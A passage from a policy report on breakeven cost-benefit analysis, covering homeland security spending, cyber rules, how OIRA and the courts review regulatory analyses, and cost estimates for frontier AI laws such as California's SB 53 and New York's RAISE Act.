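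Each row covers attacks of only one size, but security protects against all of them at once. Suppose that, without any security, the country would suffer ten $100 million attacks and one $5 billion attack every year, an attack like September 11 every ten years, and a nuclear bomb every 200 years. The expected loss would be $51 billion a year. The new spending would prevent 45% of that loss, or $23 billion, which is less than a third of what the spending costs. An official would have to expect a nuclear bomb about every 35 years for the spending to break even. Mueller and Stewart argue that anyone who does expect that should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism in particular.

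A more serious objection is that attacks may be rare because the security works. Mueller and Stewart accepted that this was possible, but replied that terrorism in the United States would have to become 35 times as deadly, killing more than 3,000 people a year, to approach the level that risk analysts conventionally regard as unacceptable. Even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded, they argued, the toll would have been far lower. But exposed plots do not include attacks that nobody began planning because success looked too unlikely. A conventional limit on acceptable risk also does not show whether benefits exceed costs. The reply therefore makes it unlikely that the spending prevented enough attacks to pay for itself, but does not rule it out.

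Mueller and Stewart also tried to estimate the baseline risk from insurance prices. In 2009, the typical premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies an annual chance of total loss below one in 30,000. They thought DHS should be able to estimate the risk if insurers could. But the federal government had promised to share insurers' losses from large attacks, so premiums probably understated the danger. Premiums also reflect only damage to the insured property, while much of the harm from terrorism falls on people other than its owners.

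In *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test, Obama Administration Confirms*, the policy analyst James Goodwin made a different complaint, that benefit-cost analysis is inadequate for decisions with many dimensions, including those about national security and environmental protection. Security spending may increase public confidence as well as safety, and Mueller and Stewart's main figures do not include a separate value for confidence. But Mueller and Stewart could name officials whose warnings had increased public fear.

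Their total is also of little use for judging any single measure, as they acknowledged. They put the cost of airport body scanners at $1.2 billion a year. To break even, the scanners would have to prevent more than one $1 billion attack a year, or one attack as costly as September 11 every 167 years. Whether they do depends on how scanners work and what attackers would try instead, and neither can be worked out from an average over $75 billion of spending.

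### Attackers who adapt

Terrorists look for ways around security measures, unlike a chemical leak that a shutoff valve is meant to prevent. *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts* (Jackson 2007) drew on RAND case studies of how armed groups responded to defenses. The studies covered the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, and Palestinian groups fighting Israel. All were sophisticated organizations that had survived for years against capable governments.

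The groups adapted in four ways. They changed how they operated, for instance by traveling and communicating differently to escape surveillance. They changed their technology, for instance by changing frequencies or building other detonators when security forces jammed the radio signals that set off bombs. They switched to undefended targets. They also attacked the defenses themselves, sometimes with larger bombs.

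When attackers move to another target, the risk reduction at the protected site overstates the benefit to the country. *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009) discusses this as risk transfer. Suppose barriers at a stadium cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack there from 2% to 1%, and so appear to prevent $10 million in expected losses a year. If 60% of the deterred attackers attack a shopping street instead and do as much damage, the true benefit is $4 million. Barriers that cost $6 million a year would then pass a breakeven test that counted only the stadium, but leave the country $2 million a year worse off.

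More generally, if a share s of the deterred attacks go elsewhere, and each does m times as much damage as it would have done at the protected site, a fall of d in the risk at that site is worth only

d × (1 − s × m)

to the country as a whole. With s at 60% and m at 2, the result is negative, and the defense raises the total loss. Jackson described how this could happen when a group that can no longer succeed with small bombs turns to vehicle bombs. Border controls are less exposed to the problem than barriers around one building, because they make it harder to reach many targets at once.

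Defenses can also lose their value over time. Jackson recommended estimating a security measure's benefit year by year rather than as a single number. In his simplest case, attackers find a way around the measure without using extra resources, and its benefit drops to zero. In another, getting around it takes money, time or skilled people, so the measure still has some benefit even though attacks continue. In the worst case, attackers turn the measure to their own use, for example by calling a tip line with false reports to lure police into an ambush.

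A breakeven analysis that ignores the decline in a measure's benefit over time will set the target too low. If the benefit falls steadily to nothing over ten years, its average is half the starting value. To cover a constant yearly cost, the measure must start with nearly twice the benefit it would need if the benefit stayed constant. The figure is slightly less than twice because discounting gives the early years more weight. An agency could reduce the decline by choosing defenses that it can modify, or by using several weaker defenses instead of one strong one. Either option may cost more at the start, and a breakeven analysis based on the first year alone would count that extra cost but not the extra protection in later years.

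### Cyber incidents, pipelines and ports

Three DHS agencies have since written large rules on cybersecurity. In April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed that companies in critical industries report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over eleven years, or about $245 million a year at a 2% discount rate. In November 2024, TSA proposed that pipeline and railroad companies set up programs to manage cyber risk, at a cost of roughly $2.1 billion over ten years. In January 2025, the Coast Guard issued a final rule that requires cybersecurity plans, training and a responsible officer for American ships and port facilities. It expected costs of about $139 million a year.

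Well-known incidents give a rough idea of what these rules would have to prevent. The thresholds below are illustrations, not the agencies' own breakeven values.

In 2017, the NotPetya malware cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. At that loss, the Coast Guard's rule would break even if it prevented one such incident about every two years. But Maersk is a Danish company that operates worldwide. If only a third of the loss had fallen on Americans, the rule would have to prevent about three such incidents every two years to break even.

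The breakeven result for the pipeline rule depends heavily on which loss the analyst counts. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and shut down a major fuel line for several days. The TSA proposal would cost roughly $210 million a year, so it would have to prevent 48 ransoms of that size annually to break even. If the fuel shortage cost the country $1 billion, preventing one such attack every five years would be enough. The $1 billion figure is an assumption, but the ransom is plainly the wrong measure of the harm because it leaves out the effects of the shutdown.

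The 2024 attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare provides a larger reference loss for CISA's proposal. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost at about $3 billion for that year, so preventing one such attack every twelve years would cover the cost of the reporting rule. But a report filed three days after an attack can't prevent that attack, so the benefit has to come from warnings that reach other companies in time and from what investigators learn. An official would need to know how often attackers reuse their methods and how quickly the next victim could respond.

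Cyberattacks happen far more often than terrorist attacks, so agencies have a better chance of estimating the baseline risk. Mandatory reports would improve those estimates. Participants in the 2011 workshop discussed a similar benefit of border rules, which give the government more information about who and what is entering the country. Agencies rarely put a value on such information, but it could reduce the guesswork in the next breakeven analysis. Attackers can still adapt, since a hacker who fails against one port can try another within minutes.

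### What a quiet decade can prove

Nobody can count the attacks that a rule prevented. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening each year and a rule cuts that to 5%, a large effect. The chance of ten years without an attack is then 35% without the rule and 60% with it. An official who at first thought the rule was equally likely to work or do nothing would, after ten years without an attack, put the chance that it worked at only 63%. If the rule instead cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, ten years without an attack would raise her estimate to just 53%.

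Foiled plots offer more direct evidence. Mueller and Stewart pointed out that passengers and crew restrained the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009. A street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square. These cases suggest that public alertness prevented attacks that expensive screening had missed. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence, because someone who abandons a plan early usually leaves no record, so a measure that deterred every attacker would have no foiled plots to count.

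Officials can learn more by measuring the steps between a rule and its goal. Before the border rule took effect everywhere, for example, the agency could have sent testers with false papers through crossings with and without the new cards. If officers caught 40% of the false papers at crossings without the cards and 80% at crossings with them, the agency would have evidence for one of those steps, that the new cards help officers catch false papers. It would still need to judge how many terrorists use false papers and what they would do instead.

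The workshop that RAND helped to run recommended pilot programs and phased introductions for this reason. It cited a border agency's rule that required importers to submit more information about sea cargo before it arrived. The agency was unsure about the rule's costs and other effects, so it issued an interim version and left room to change the final one. An agency that does this can at least replace its cost estimates with measured costs and recalculate the breakeven value.

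Retrospective studies of security measures can also narrow the range. In *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) found that analysts can value a relative improvement in security without knowing how secure the system was initially, provided they assume rational decisions. Uncertainties about risk reduction were large, but they concluded that analysts can bound them by varying the assumptions. For the border rule, evidence that it removed between 1% and 5% of terrorism losses would have justified rejecting it at the standard risk level, even if nobody knew how many attacks it had stopped.

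## How the White House and the courts treat a breakeven argument

A federal agency that defends a rule with a breakeven analysis has to satisfy OIRA before issuing it, and may then have to satisfy a judge. OIRA checks whether the benefits justify the costs and whether the rule fits the president's program. A judge asks whether the agency obeyed the law and explained its decision. Congress and the state legislatures face neither review of their economic reasoning, so they can pass a frontier AI law without a breakeven analysis. A federal agency that writes regulations under a federal law of this kind usually has to address whether the benefits justify the costs.

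### What OIRA can do with a weak analysis

OIRA normally reviews a major rule twice, once before the agency proposes it and again before the agency makes it final. Its staff can ask the agency to redo the analysis or change the rule, and its administrator can return the rule with a public letter. Formal returns are rare. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA from 2007 to 2009, said that it returned less than 1% of the rules it reviewed and that agencies withdrew about another 6%. John Graham used the power more than most administrators, returning 14 rules in 2001, his first year in charge, but only four in 2002.

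These low figures could mean that agencies drop their weakest rules before OIRA sees them, but many rules with thin analysis still get through. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 (22%) came with numbers for at least some costs and some benefits. Robinson told OMB in 2023 that agencies often ignore parts of its guidance. She could not tell whether they lacked data, time or knowledge, disagreed with the guidance, or feared that a good analysis would undermine a policy the administration wanted.

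OIRA has only about 50 staff, and they work for the president. Bridget Dooling, a former OIRA official, wrote that staff call it "getting rolled" when political judgments override their technical objections. A president who badly wants a rule will probably get it, even if its breakeven analysis is poor.

OIRA is therefore more likely to trim a rule than to stop it, and a detailed breakeven analysis makes trimming easier. Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents and hire outside auditors. It calculates that, to break even, the reports would have to remove 1% of the baseline risk and the audits another 30%. OIRA's staff could accept the reports and ask the agency to defend the audits or drop them. If the agency had offered only general remarks about safety, the staff would have had much less basis for singling out the audits. This gives agencies a reason to be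 vague, although vagueness can hurt them later in court.

### When a judge can examine the analysis

Nobody can sue an agency for breaking Executive Order 12866, because the order creates no rights that a court can enforce. Challengers need a statute, usually the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Cecot and Viscusi, 2015) divides the resulting disputes into three kinds: whether the law allows the agency to weigh costs and benefits, whether the law requires it to, and whether the agency did it well enough.

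Judges start by deferring to the agency. In a case about how long truck drivers may work, the trucking industry called the rule too strict and safety groups called it too weak. The D.C. Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, described its review as "highly deferential". It upheld nearly all of the rule because the remaining disputes were technical and the agency was better placed to settle them.

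Courts defer to agencies' analyses only up to a point. Cecot and Viscusi quote one decision in which judges warned that a serious flaw in a benefit-cost analysis can make a rule unreasonable, and another in which judges were reluctant to reject a complex rule over a single wrong number. A court would probably accept a breakeven analysis with a disputed discount rate, but probably not one that divides a rule's cost by a loss the rule could not prevent.

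Congress can also demand more, as it did in the pipeline safety statute, which requires a "reasoned determination" that a standard's benefits justify its costs. Executive Order 12866 has almost the same test, but companies can enforce this one because it is in a statute. In GPA Midstream v. Department of Transportation, the D.C. Circuit (2023) ruled against a requirement for automatic or remote-controlled shutoff valves on some of the pipelines that collect gas and oil from wells. The agency had said nothing about the costs and benefits for those pipelines until it issued the final rule, so the industry could not comment on them. The following year, the D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected four more pipeline standards because the agency had not made the reasoned determination.

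An agency under a statute like this should publish its breakeven value with the proposed rule, along with its reasons for expecting the rule to exceed it, because even a sensible value may come too late if it first appears in the final rule.

### Three defeats

The law requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and capital formation. In 2010 the SEC required companies to include board candidates nominated by some shareholders in the voting papers they send out. The D.C. Circuit threw the rule out in *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011), holding that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". The SEC had assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it considered the benefits, but seldom when it considered the costs. It also hadn't estimated what companies would spend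 on opposing the candidates, or adequately explained why it couldn't.

The SEC had not relied on a breakeven analysis, but an agency could easily make the same mistake in one. If it assumes that few firms will have to comply, which lowers the cost and so the breakeven value, it cannot then assume that the rule will prevent accidents at every firm. The decision also shows that an agency still has to estimate costs, the starting point of a breakeven analysis, when benefits are hard to measure.

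The SEC lost again in 2023, in Chamber of Commerce v. SEC. It had required companies that buy back their own shares to disclose their daily purchases and the reasons for them. The SEC said it could not quantify most of the rule's economic effects, but business groups had suggested ways to do so. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the SEC should have considered those suggestions. It gave the agency 30 days to repair the rule and struck the rule down in December after the agency failed to do so. An agency that uses breakeven analysis because it cannot quantify a benefit should expect a similar challenge, and will need to answer anyone who proposes a workable way to estimate that benefit.

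An older Fifth Circuit decision, Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA (1991), is a greater threat to rules against catastrophes. The court overturned a ban on almost all asbestos products. It accepted that unquantified benefits can "tip the balance in close cases", but not that they can make up for a large gap between costs and measured benefits. The EPA had counted only the lives saved up to 2000 and treated later ones as an additional, unquantified benefit, although it could have estimated them.

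A judge who followed that reasoning strictly would accept a breakeven analysis in which the unquantified benefit had to cover the last $10 million of a $200 million cost, but might reject one in which it had to cover the whole $200 million. Rules against disasters that have never happened usually need it to cover the whole cost. However, the asbestos statute had its own demanding requirements, and the court was particularly annoyed that the EPA had left out benefits it could have counted, so an agency that cannot estimate a probability is in a better position than the EPA was.

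Masur and Posner, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, call this case and Business Roundtable the two "most vilified" in administrative law, and note that nearly every scholar who has written about them has condemned them. They defend both decisions because the agencies' analyses were seriously defective. Since they object to bad analysis, not missing numbers, even their view poses little threat to a careful breakeven analysis.

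### Benefits that agencies don't have to measure

The D.C. Circuit has been more lenient with agencies that could not measure a benefit and explained why. In 2013 it upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule that required more investment funds to register and report data. The industry complained that the Commission had not quantified how much the data would help prevent a future financial crisis. As Sunstein recounts in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the court answered that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable", and that when Congress wants a rigorous quantitative analysis, it writes that into the statute.

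The court went further in 2014, in National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC. The SEC had required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at an initial cost of $3 billion to $4 billion. The agency could not estimate how much violence the rule would prevent. The court upheld the economic analysis anyway, writing that even if the SEC could count the lives saved, comparing them with dollars would be an "apples-to-bricks comparison". It struck down part of the rule on free-speech grounds.

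Breakeven analysis is meant to allow such comparisons. At today's value of a statistical life, $3 billion is equivalent to about 219 deaths, and a reader can ask whether the rule would prevent that many. The court did not require the SEC to do this analysis and seems to have thought it pointless. So in the D.C. Circuit, a breakeven analysis helps show that an agency has thought about its rule, but it is not legally required. Companies can often choose which appeals court hears their case, so a cautious agency should prepare for the Fifth Circuit too.

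Sunstein took a similar view of what courts should demand. In 2018 he considered a $600 million rule that would lower the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount. He thought the agency would be wise to do a breakeven analysis, but that a court should not require one, because a crisis is so expensive. If a crisis cost $150 billion, the rule would break even by lowering the risk 0.4 percentage points.

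His earlier article has a harder example, a rule that costs between $700 million and $2 billion. He took $150 billion as the low estimate for a financial meltdown, while the high estimate was $3 trillion or $51 trillion, depending on the analyst. The fall in probability that the rule needs depends on which figures the agency uses:

| Loss from a meltdown | Rule costs $700 million | Rule costs $2 billion |
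|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 1 in 214 | 1 in 75 |
| $3 trillion | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,500 |
| $51 trillion | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 25,500 |

Sunstein thought the rule would pass if the agency could plausibly claim a reduction of about 1 in 75, since every other cell in the table requires less. He conceded that this might seem a lot for a single rule. If it is too much, the agency would have to defend one of the larger loss estimates. He also acknowledged that some scholars regard any such number as a pretense of knowledge. He compared financial regulators to the environmental regulators of the 1970s, who also thought they could not do benefit-cost analysis.

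He was less sure that judges should review these calculations. Judges are generalists, and three Republican appointees would probably be more sympathetic to an industry challenge than three Democratic ones. Litigation also takes up time that the agency could spend on other work, and he wrote that judicial review might itself fail a benefit-cost test.

### A case that came close

No decision discussed so far depended on a breakeven value. A dispute over loans to service members might have led to such a decision. The Department of Defense's *Limitations on Terms of Consumer Credit Extended to Service Members and Dependents* (2015) extended a 36% cap on yearly interest to many more types of loan. When the department proposed the rule, it expected a cost of about $96 million in the first year. It also estimated what the government would save if fewer service members had to leave the forces involuntarily.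 With these estimates, a reader can do a breakeven analysis by asking how many departures the rule would have to prevent to cover its cost.

Pawnbrokers sued over the rule but did not challenge that reasoning. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, they argued that the Department should have exempted pawn loans or left out certain fees. They also objected to the loss of a legal protection for lenders who relied on a borrower's statement that he was not in the military, to the treatment of small businesses, and to the signature on the published rule. In *Huntco Pawn Holdings, LLC v. U.S. Dep't of Def.* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to block the rule while the case continued, finding that the pawnbrokers were unlikely to win on any of these points.

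The ruling is a weak precedent for breakeven analysis because it was preliminary and nobody had raised the issue. It is more useful as a precedent on evidence. The Department had only anecdotes to show that borrowers' statements were being misused, but the judge accepted them because agencies don't have to produce data they cannot reasonably obtain. An agency regulating an unprecedented risk could make the same argument about its estimate of how effective a rule would be.

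### Could a poor analysis stop a frontier AI rule?

In mid-2024 there were good reasons to think that neither OIRA nor the courts would reject a frontier AI rule for relying on a breakeven argument. The Biden administration generally favored regulation, so OIRA had little reason to block a rule that the White House wanted. Few lawsuits were decided on the substance of a benefit-cost analysis, and judges mostly accepted a disputed assumption if the agency had given a reason for it. A rule would probably have survived if the agency used an ordinary discount rate and explained its estimates at length.

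This forecast still had large gaps. An agency can drop a rule after an unfavorable analysis before anyone else sees it, and outsiders cannot count such cases. Agencies also differ in how well they do in court. Revesz and Michael Livermore reported that a typical administration wins about 70% of challenges to its rules, but that by July 2019 the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90%. Those defeats had many causes, so the figures reflect general care in rulemaking more than economics.

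In June 2024 the Supreme Court, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, ended Chevron deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The ruling has a limited effect on breakeven analysis, which concerns facts and policy rather than the meaning of a statute. The Court said that judges still review agencies' decisions on facts and policy deferentially.

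But whether the agency can use its analysis depends on what the statute means. Suppose an agency relies on an old consumer protection law to make AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Before 2024, a court that found the law unclear might have accepted the agency's reading. Now judges decide for themselves whether the law covers such testing, and whether words like "appropriate" or "feasible" require the agency to weigh costs. If they read the law too narrowly to cover the testing, they will strike down the rule even if it far exceeds its breakeven value.

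Courts can defer to an agency on facts and still block its rule. The day before Loper Bright, in Ohio v. EPA, the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the EPA had probably failed to answer an important objection adequately. The objection was that the rule's cost-effectiveness calculations assumed 23 states would participate, when many of them might drop out. An AI rule could face a similar objection if its breakeven value assumed that the rule would cover every major developer.

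### A budget that counts only costs

The larger change has come from the White House. Besides its ten-for-one requirement, Executive Order 14192 limits the total cost that agencies may impose. For fiscal year 2025, the combined cost of new rules and repeals had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, OMB sets an allowance for each agency.

The chemical-plant rule discussed earlier costs a net $40 million a year and breaks even if it prevents a $3 billion accident every 75 years. If the regulator had convincing evidence that the rule would prevent one every 20 years, its benefits would be worth $150 million a year, and it would easily pass under Executive Order 12866. Under the newer order, the agency would still have to find savings to offset the rule's costs, and the accidents prevented wouldn't count as savings.

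The budget ignores both monetized and unquantified benefits, but in practice it puts rules with unquantified benefits at a greater disadvantage. An agency looking for old rules to repeal can claim the full saving from each. Critics can compare that saving with a rule's monetized benefits if it has any, but when the rule is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened, they may only be able to describe its benefits in words.

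The administration argues that regulations may look reasonable individually but together slow growth, discourage innovation and raise prices, and that an agency spending other people's money has no natural limit on its spending. The argument has some force, since agencies that test rules one at a time can also count the same prevented attack as a benefit of several rules. A cap gives agencies a reason to look for such overlaps, but it is a crude tool because the number of rules an agency can repeal is unrelated to how much a new rule would achieve.

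Experience with the two-for-one version in Trump's first term suggests such limits may do less than either side expects. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that eight of nine deregulatory actions it sampled would probably have happened anyway. Three of the five agencies it studied did not have to postpone any planned rules. The Coast Guard was affected more and gave lower priority to 13 projects, including rules on offshore activities and fishing vessels. The current limit is five times as strict, so those results may not carry over.

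Trump's extension of OIRA review to the independent agencies closes a gap that Sunstein discussed in 2014, when OIRA could only help financial regulators informally. Sunstein leaned toward including these agencies if OIRA had enough staff, but he worried about delay and OIRA's limited knowledge of finance. The administration argues that officials who wield executive power should answer to an elected president. Opponents answer that Congress made these agencies independent so that presidents could not steer them. If the SEC uses a breakeven argument to justify a rule against financial crises, it now has to persuade the White House as well as the court that decided Business Roundtable.

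### Taking the dollar value off cleaner air

In January 2026, the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine soot and ozone until it had more confidence in its models. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) traces the change to an otherwise routine rule on gas turbine emissions. For decades, the agency had compared the cost of pollution controls with a dollar value for the illness and deaths they prevent. It now argued that the dollar values for these two pollutants conveyed more certainty than the science supports, though it would still estimate the tons of pollution.

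The concern about false precision is reasonable, since the values the EPA used for smog-forming emissions in its 2012 oil and gas rule differed 25-fold. But the usual response to a wide range is to report it. Soot reductions have supplied most of the monetized benefits in many EPA air rules, so leaving them out can make a rule appear to have costs and almost no benefits.

The change also leaves the benefit without a dollar value, and the 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to do a threshold analysis in that case. Suppose new controls cost $10 million a year and remove 1,000 tons of pollution. They break even if each ton removed is worth $10,000. An official can still do this calculation as easily as before, but the EPA has disowned the figures she would have compared with the $10,000. She could still consult the published studies, but she would be relying on evidence that her own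 agency has called too uncertain.

Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) accuses the administration of making the change to ease deregulation. It suggests, though only as "an argument", that courts might object because the Supreme Court has treated harm to health as a relevant cost and, in a 1980 case about benzene, called on agencies to quantify the risks of toxic chemicals. The EPA has given a reason for its change, and a court would have to decide whether uncertainty about the size of a benefit justifies leaving out its value altogether.

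The estimated effect of a repeal depends heavily on what the agency counts. Administration officials said that ending greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks would save Americans over $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, found that this figure leaves out every benefit of the standards, and that one of the EPA's own calculations shows a net cost of billions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the cost of the repeal at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports that correcting the EPA's assumptions and accounting errors produces a net loss of $670 billion.

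Breakeven analysis also works for a repeal, with the savings in place of the cost. In September 2026 the EPA (2026) announced that it was repealing most of the Biden administration's greenhouse gas requirements for power plants, and estimated the savings at more than $300 billion. At $13.7 million a life, and ignoring when the savings and deaths occur, $300 billion is equivalent to about 22,000 deaths. If the repeal causes more deaths than that, or an equivalent mixture of deaths, illness and climate damage, its harms outweigh the savings.

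A later administration could use the EPA's reasoning to support regulation. If uncertainty is a good enough reason to leave a benefit without a dollar value, an agency could also leave out the cost of the innovation that a rule discourages, which is often at least as uncertain as the health effects of soot. Leaving out that cost would lower the rule's breakeven value.

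## How the costs of frontier AI laws have been estimated

State legislatures have passed the main frontier AI laws in the United States. OIRA does not review state laws, so the official figures mostly cover costs to the government. Trade groups, consultants and think tanks have tried to estimate the other costs, but their figures measure very different things.

### Who has to estimate what

A federal agency's frontier AI rule may cover so few companies that its costs alone stay below the $100 million a year that triggers a full impact analysis. If fifteen developers had to comply, they would need to spend an average of about $6.7 million a year each to reach that threshold. For smaller rules, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to estimate only the hours spent on forms and reports.

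The Congressional Budget Office estimates how bills in Congress would change federal spending and revenue. It also reports whether new duties on private companies would cost them more than a set amount, now roughly $200 million a year. It does not normally estimate the value of the harm a bill would prevent.

California's legislature looks at costs more narrowly. State Senator Anna Caballero said at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that the Appropriations Committee considers what a bill will "cost the state to implement" and leaves policy to other committees. Those committees don't necessarily estimate the other costs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzes a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Its section on fiscal effects notes only that the bill has some. The committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because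 they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. It may have been right, but it didn't estimate what the requirements would cost.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) put the Department of Justice's costs at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee also listed costs it could not estimate, such as court time and any University of California spending on running the cluster. It gave no figure for developers' costs or for the catastrophes the law aims to prevent.

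Such an estimate depends little on what developers pay, as SB 53's amendments show. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes July amendments that added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, and exempted developers with revenue under $100 million. By September the bill no longer required audits, and its full set of duties applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million. These changes could have greatly altered developers' costs, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated the August budget figures. Those figures still included the Justice Department's cost of reviewing incident reports, although the final bill sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

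Under a proposed California ballot measure, a new commission would collect registration fees from AI companies and yearly assessments of up to 0.5% of their revenue from California (*Fiscal Impact Estimate Report*, 2026). A developer with $10 billion of such revenue could pay $50 million a year in assessments. An analyst who counts these charges as a cost should not also count the commission's budget, because the charges pay for it.

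### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report quarterly on their most advanced AI work. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would have sent them questions about training plans, security, ownership of the finished model and safety test results. They would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days for any follow-up questions.

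In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks of one employee's time. If there were five, each would spend an average of 1,000 hours a year. The Bureau did not explain how it got the 5,000-hour figure or convert it into dollars. For a different rule, California's economists used a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour. At that rate, 5,000 hours would cost about $503,000.

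CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially on a quarterly schedule. It asked for one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer questions. SIIA, a software industry association, also called quarterly reports a significant burden in its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual ones. Companies know better than the Bureau how long their own reports take, but their trade groups have a reason to give high estimates.

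*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a much higher estimate from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, who told a trade publication that companies could pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. If she meant the cost to each company, the implied workload at that lawyer's wage would be 17 to 24 times the Bureau's average. But Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so Wan was probably guessing at other companies' costs.

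The Bureau's figure covers only the cost of reporting. The proposal asked companies for the results of safety tests they had already run and did not require any testing. A low figure is therefore plausible, but it is little help in estimating the cost of a law that requires testing. The Bureau described the benefits without quantifying them. It said the reports would help the government judge whether models were reliable enough for military suppliers and prepare for enemies who might use AI to develop weapons.

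The proposal carried out an executive order of October 2023 that has since been repealed, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's note on chip exports. The Bureau does not seem to have issued a final rule, so nobody can check the estimate of 5,000 hours against the time companies actually spent.

### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated the burden another way. He told the AI systems ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company, and asked each how many hours the company would need to comply in the first year and in each later year. He did this for the Commerce proposal and for two sets of new California privacy rules, for which official estimates existed. One set requires businesses to assess the risks of handling personal data, and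 the other governs software that makes important decisions about people.

| Rule | Official estimate, first-year hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting proposal | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

The models predicted much higher costs than officials did for later years of the California rules. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one for the Commerce proposal and mostly below it for automated decisions. These first-year estimates don't fit Rinehart's conclusion that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did. Claude's estimate for the Commerce proposal was four times ChatGPT's, and the models disagreed with one another about as much as they disagreed with officials.

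It is also unclear which estimate is right. Rinehart compared the models with official figures, which he considers unreliable. He cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found that 76 did not convert hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. If official estimates are that poor, a model may be wrong whether or not it agrees with them.

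Rinehart took encouragement from work by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate the attitudes of 1,052 real people. But they gave the models long interviews with those people and then checked the models' answers against the people's own. Rinehart had no interviews with compliance staff to give his models and no records of actual hours to check their estimates against. He fairly described all the estimates as "heroic" and the models' figures as a gut check.

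Three months later, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act, a bill that state legislators were still debating. The models estimated that a frontier developer would spend 1,070 to 2,810 hours on compliance in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. He described the first-year burden as equivalent to a full-time employee's work. At the lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. An outside law firm charging $1,000 an hour would raise the top figure to $2.8 million, so the hourly rate affects the estimate more than the choice of model does.

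Those hours were also estimated for an earlier version of the bill. The June version, which Rinehart described, would have required regular outside audits, five years of detailed testing records and yearly reviews of safety procedures, and would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, with more weight on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Developers may therefore never spend some of the hours estimated for the June version's most time-consuming duties. A figure for the law itself would require repeating the exercise on the final text or, better, asking the developers.

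SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so developers have now had most of a year to publish their safety plans and model reports. If a few of them disclosed how many hours this took, analysts could check the language models' time estimates against real figures for the first time.

### What developers would do anyway

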